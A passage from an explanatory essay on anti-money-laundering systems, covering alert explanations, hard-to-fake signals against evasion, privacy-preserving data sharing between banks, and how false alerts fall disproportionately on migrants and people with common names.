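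Banks also have a reason to exaggerate the danger of disclosure. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that institutions will tend to overstate the risk of gaming when secrecy hides their own lapses, biases and lack of effort. U.S. Bank hid its alert caps from its regulator. This did nothing to stop launderers, but it allowed the bank to keep reviewing too few cases.

Much of the conflict disappears once a bank decides who should get which explanation.

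| Who wants to know | What the bank can explain | Danger of helping launderers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Full rules, thresholds and test results | Low, since supervisors keep them confidential |
| Analyst | Why a particular customer raised an alert | Moderate, since staff can take bribes |
| Customer | Which documents would settle a question | Low, if the documents are hard to fake |
| Public | General methods and error rates | Low, since typologies are already public |

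Some evidence suggests that explaining alerts to analysts helps. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that flags suspected money mules and uses a language model to explain each alert. In a month of live use by three analysts, about 270 of its 302 alerts (89%) were useful, compared with about 130 of 211 a month (61%) under the old rules. The analysts said the explanations made alerts easier to review. But one month is a short trial, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the new model, and nobody measured how many mules the system missed.

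Banks are not allowed to disclose information about laundering alerts, so a customer who loses an account may never learn why and has little chance of correcting a mistake.

### Making evasion more expensive

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) explains that, in these models, whether anyone tries to change a feature depends on how difficult or expensive it is to change. A bank should therefore rely more on signals that are hard to fake, even if easily faked ones predict crime better today. Changing the spelling of a name takes almost no effort, while a government's digital signature or a ship's recorded movements are much harder to alter. Some changes also defeat their own purpose, as in Hardt and colleagues' example of a spammer who removes the harmful link from a message and so no longer earns any money from it.

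The best signals are hard to fake and easy for honest people to supply. Other signals can be even harder for honest people to supply than for launderers to fake. A long credit history, for example, is hard to fake quickly, but a recent immigrant can't produce one either.

The cost of evasion also changes over time. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm whose decisions in one round affect the cost of evasion in the next. For example, a bank that leaves a mule network alone for a year lets the network's accounts build up a year of ordinary-looking history, which makes the next scheme cheaper. Acting early can therefore stop the first payments and also keep later schemes from becoming cheaper.

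Several layers of checks make evasion harder only if a single change can't defeat them all. A second learned model that examines the same payments may add little, since the edits that fooled one kind of model in the TransXion experiments also hurt the performance of another. A payment model and a check of official ownership records are more likely to fail independently, because rearranging payments doesn't change who owns the company.

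Frequent retraining also helps, but it can't repair labels that are wrong or missing. Adversarial training partly avoids this problem because the altered examples come with known labels, but it protects mainly against the alterations its designers thought of. Supervisors' screening tests, such as those behind the HKMA's reviews, likewise use names whose correct answers are known. Neither method replaces testers who get a fixed number of tries and change their approach after each failure, as a determined evader would.

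### Sharing data between banks

Banks could pool their records to find schemes that launderers split across several banks, but they tend not to. *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2025) lists regulatory, legal, commercial and privacy reasons for this. The researchers therefore designed a method for two institutions to search for laundering together without showing each other their payments.

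The method looks for the scatter-gather pattern, with the source of the money at one institution and its final destination at the other. It has four steps:

1. For each of its accounts, the sending institution lists the transfers to the other institution that the account's money passed through.
2. The receiving institution makes the same kind of list for the transfers that fed each of its own accounts.
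3. Each institution turns its lists into short fingerprints, which tend to match when two lists are similar. It puts them in a Bloom filter, a compact table that can show whether an item is probably present without listing the contents.
4. The institutions compare fingerprints. A match suggests that two accounts are the two ends of one scheme.

Tian and colleagues tried this on payments between Alipay, a Chinese mobile payment platform, and E-Commerce Bank. After they removed irrelevant transactions, the data covered about 49 million accounts and 34 million transactions. They then checked a random sample of 100 groups that the method had found.

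- In 59 groups, more than half of the accounts were already known to be illicit.
- Another 39 groups contained at least one illicit account.
- The remaining two were not laundering groups.

This is unusually good evidence because the payments were real. But it gives little information about recall, because nobody knows how many groups the method missed and the companies did not disclose how many it found. One illicit account in a group is weak evidence that the whole group was laundering. The check relied on accounts the companies had already identified, so it could not confirm new discoveries.

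On two sets of simulated payments, the method did at least as well as an older search that could see all the data. In the set that divided the accounts evenly between the institutions, its F1 score was 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the older search. Institutions may therefore be able to get much of the benefit of pooling their data without pooling it. But the method requires them to identify the accounts they have in common, and the experiments used only two institutions. Launderers could also move to banks that don't take part.

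Sharing warnings about a person puts honest customers at more risk than searching jointly for payment patterns, because a mistaken warning follows the person from bank to bank. Banks should share the evidence and its source with each warning, correct mistakes at every bank that received it, and investigate before they close an account.

### Who bears the errors?

False alerts tend to fall on the same people. Suppose three banks each wrongly flag 1% of innocent names. If their mistakes were independent, an innocent person who applied to all three would have a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged by all of them. But the banks compare names with much the same lists, often by similar methods, so someone whose name resembles a listed one may be flagged by all three. The chance that an innocent applicant is flagged every time could therefore be close to one in 100.

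A suppression list helps a wrongly flagged customer only at the bank that keeps it. People with common names probably get more than their share of false alerts, and so do people whose names come from the languages most common on OFAC's lists, such as Russian and Arabic.

Recent migrants can run into trouble at several stages. They may have a short credit history, a foreign document and a name with several Latin spellings. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) notes that a new account held by a non-domestic customer is also commonly treated as a sign of higher risk. Each signal may be reasonable by itself, but together they can push an honest person over the threshold.

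The same paper describes a bank that flags one demographic group more often than another. Different payment behaviour explains part of the gap, but members of the first group are still more likely to be flagged than people in the second who behave similarly. A bank could test for this by changing only the protected characteristic in a customer's record and checking whether the score changes. The case is an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such bias is.

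Measures against gaming can widen these gaps. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the cutoff to guard against gaming therefore placed a greater burden on creditworthy Black borrowers. They also showed that the gap in burden grows as the cutoff rises when two groups have identical scores but one finds it harder to change them. A bank that lowers its alert threshold to catch evaders could likewise place a greater burden on any group whose honest members already score close to it.

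Official figures on wrongly flagged people are scarce, and a count of closed accounts would not show how many closures were mistakes. The clearest figure is still the US inspector general's finding that the money was legal in 91% of the structuring cases checked. Investigators had reason to favour cases involving legal money, so the share among all reports may be lower. But if even half of the 1.25 million reports that cited structuring in a year concerned legal money, that would be more than 600,000 reports.

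Banks have little financial reason to count the customers whose accounts they wrongly close. Regulators can fine a bank for the launderers it misses, while a wrongful closure mostly harms the customer. A bank that considered that harm when setting its threshold would probably choose a less aggressive one, or spend more on reviewing alerts before acting.

A bank could also make its mistakes easier to correct. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either manipulate their data or make a real improvement. Their choice depends on how hard each option is and how much effect it has, and moving the threshold changes only who does which. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) found that releasing some information about a rule can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do so. For example,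 a bank questioning a large deposit could ask for the contract from a house sale without revealing which amount triggered the alert. An honest seller can usually find the contract in minutes, while a launderer would have to forge one that matches the public property register.
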